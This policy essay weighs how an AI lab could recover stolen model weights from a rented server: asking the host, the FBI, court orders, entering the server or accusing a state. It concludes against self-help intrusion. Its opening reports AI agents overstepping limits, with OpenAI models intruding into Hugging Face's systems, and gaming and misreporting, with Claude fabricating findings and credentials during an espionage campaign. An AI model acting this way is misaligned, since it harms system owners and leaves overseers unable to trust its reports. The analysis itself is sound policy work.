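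These incidents are directly relevant to a search for stolen weights, even though none of the agents was looking for stolen property. An agent told to find the files could use a third party's server to reach them, as OpenAI's models used Hugging Face. It could also report false findings. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up data, including login credentials that did not work. Later models may do this less, but a lab would still need people to check an agent's evidence before accusing a company or a state.

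The aftermath of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face partly shows how others receive a lab that enters somebody's computer. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, was less forgiving. It concluded that American law would probably prohibit a human from doing the same things, and that the difficulty was that no human operator had directed them.

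A lab that sent an agent to track down its stolen weights would lose most of that excuse, because it would have chosen the task and, after July 2026, could hardly claim not to have known what agents might do. It might get more public sympathy than OpenAI because it was a victim, but the server's owner could still report the intrusion.

### A hypothetical case: weights on a rented server

In a hypothetical case, a lab in California finds that somebody copied about a terabyte from one of its research systems over a weekend. The files went to a server that a shell company rents from a hosting company in a third country, which has working courts and police and is on good terms with both the United States and China. A week later, a chatbot at an address belonging to the same hosting company starts answering questions much as the lab's unreleased model does. The lab suspects a Chinese competitor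 but cannot prove it, and it does not know how many other copies exist.

| Step | What the lab might get | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the host | A disconnected server, a preserved disk, perhaps the customer's details | The customer |
| Go to the FBI | Intelligence, and a route to the local police | Some of the lab's own lawyers and staff; Beijing, if charges follow |
| Seek a court order | Disclosure or a shutdown that the host has to carry out | The customer, if it is willing to appear in court |
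| Enter the server | Quick evidence of what is there | The host, its government, other labs, and possibly Beijing |
| Accuse a state publicly | Attention and pressure for sanctions | That state, and companies that sanctions would hurt |

Asking the hosting company for help is the fastest lawful step and would annoy the fewest people. Rackspace cooperated in 2010, and Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers, so labs know whom to contact. A careful host might refuse to identify its customer without a legal order, but it could disconnect the machine for breach of contract.

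A host asked to preserve evidence of stolen weights might warn the customer storing them. Some middlemen profit from the abuse. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and a lab would be unwise to send a confidential request to a host with that kind of business. A cooperative host poses a smaller problem, because preserving the evidence means preserving a working copy of the model. The lab would want the disk sealed and disconnected, with as few people as possible able to read it.

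The FBI could ask the local police to seize the server. In the Sophos case, this took the Dutch police two days. The lab itself might resist if it worried about how far the investigation would reach, for instance into customers' conversations or its research, as Google worried when it turned away an FBI agent. The FBI might also want to watch the server for months, while the lab wants it switched off the same day. The Chinese government would probably object only later, if prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen, as they did in the Sophos case.

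A court order would suit a host that wants to help but needs legal protection. An American court could order American companies, such as a domain registrar or a payment processor, to stop serving the shell company. The lab would probably need a local court to act on the server itself. In England and some other common-law countries, a judge can order an innocent company involved in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose what it knows, and can forbid it to tell its customer. Technology companies are used to working through courts, as Google did against IPIDEA. Probably only a customer with a genuine claim to the files would have good grounds to complain.

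If the lab entered the server, the host would object to the intrusion, and its government might object on principle, as the French analyst Roussey did to American plans for private hack-backs. Other labs might object too, because the server could hold their weights if the thief had robbed them as well. Those weights would be worth far more to a competitor than most of what Google could have seen in Taiwan, and the other labs would have only the intruding lab's word that it had not copied them.

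Beijing's likely reaction is harder to judge because Beijing seems to have said nothing in public about Google's entry or Sophos's implant. In August 2025, Chinese officials complained about cyberattacks that the US government had allegedly launched against China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). An American lab that entered a Chinese company's rented server in Singapore would fit that complaint, especially if the lab had Pentagon contracts. But a public protest would amount to admitting that the server was Chinese, which may give Beijing a reason to keep quiet again.

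The US government might well say nothing. It did not charge Google after Aurora, and a lab's proof of a Chinese theft would be useful to an administration that has made such accusations itself. But nobody can promise a lab that treatment, and officials already watching the same server as the lab might be furious.

An accusation against a state would be received much as the earlier ones were. Beijing would call it groundless, though Washington would be more likely to back the lab than it was to back Google. Some American companies would worry that sanctions would follow. China's Commerce Ministry said, in CSET's translation, that nearly 200 startups had urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry had an interest in citing them, but companies that build on those models do stand to lose from sanctions. The thief would also learn from the accusation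 that the lab had found the server, so the lab would do better to wait until the host or the police had secured the disk.

A lab that traced its stolen weights to a server could call the host, the FBI and a local lawyer on the same day, so it would have little reason to enter the server before hearing from them.

### Do the stakes justify more latitude?

The argument for giving labs more freedom than Google had is that a stolen model could harm the public as well as the lab. Anthropic warned that models built by illicit distillation probably lack the safeguards that stop people using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief would have the whole model rather than an imitation. On this view, a rule that makes the lab wait for a warrant while the files are still spreading protects a server's owner but puts everyone else at risk.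 The argument also fits Huang's self-help privilege, which he meant for emergencies that leave no time to go to court.

This argument is unpersuasive because entering the server usually wouldn't stop the spread when copying takes only two hours. In the rare case where the lab arrives before the thief has made a second copy, it would have to delete the files or disable the machine, not just look. That is more serious than anything Google is known to have done in Taiwan, and a mistake could wreck an innocent company's systems. A hosting company can shut the machine down faster and knows what else is running on it.

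High stakes also make errors more dangerous. A government that considers frontier AI a national security matter may see a lab's intrusion as an attack by the lab's home state and respond to that state. China could claim the same right to intrude for its own labs, as Broeders expected, and its Commerce Ministry already says that American companies have distilled Chinese models. AI agents could also carry out hundreds of intrusions based on one doubtful decision before anyone had reviewed the first.

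The danger of a lab entering a server by itself seems greater than the benefit in most cases. The stakes are a much better reason for hosts and police to answer a lab within hours, and for labs to arrange contacts with them before a theft.

Tracing the weights is hard when a host ignores the lab and the police in the host's country won't help. Entering the host's servers without permission might then be the only way to find out whether the weights are there. A government could decide to do that, using its own intelligence agencies and answering for the consequences.
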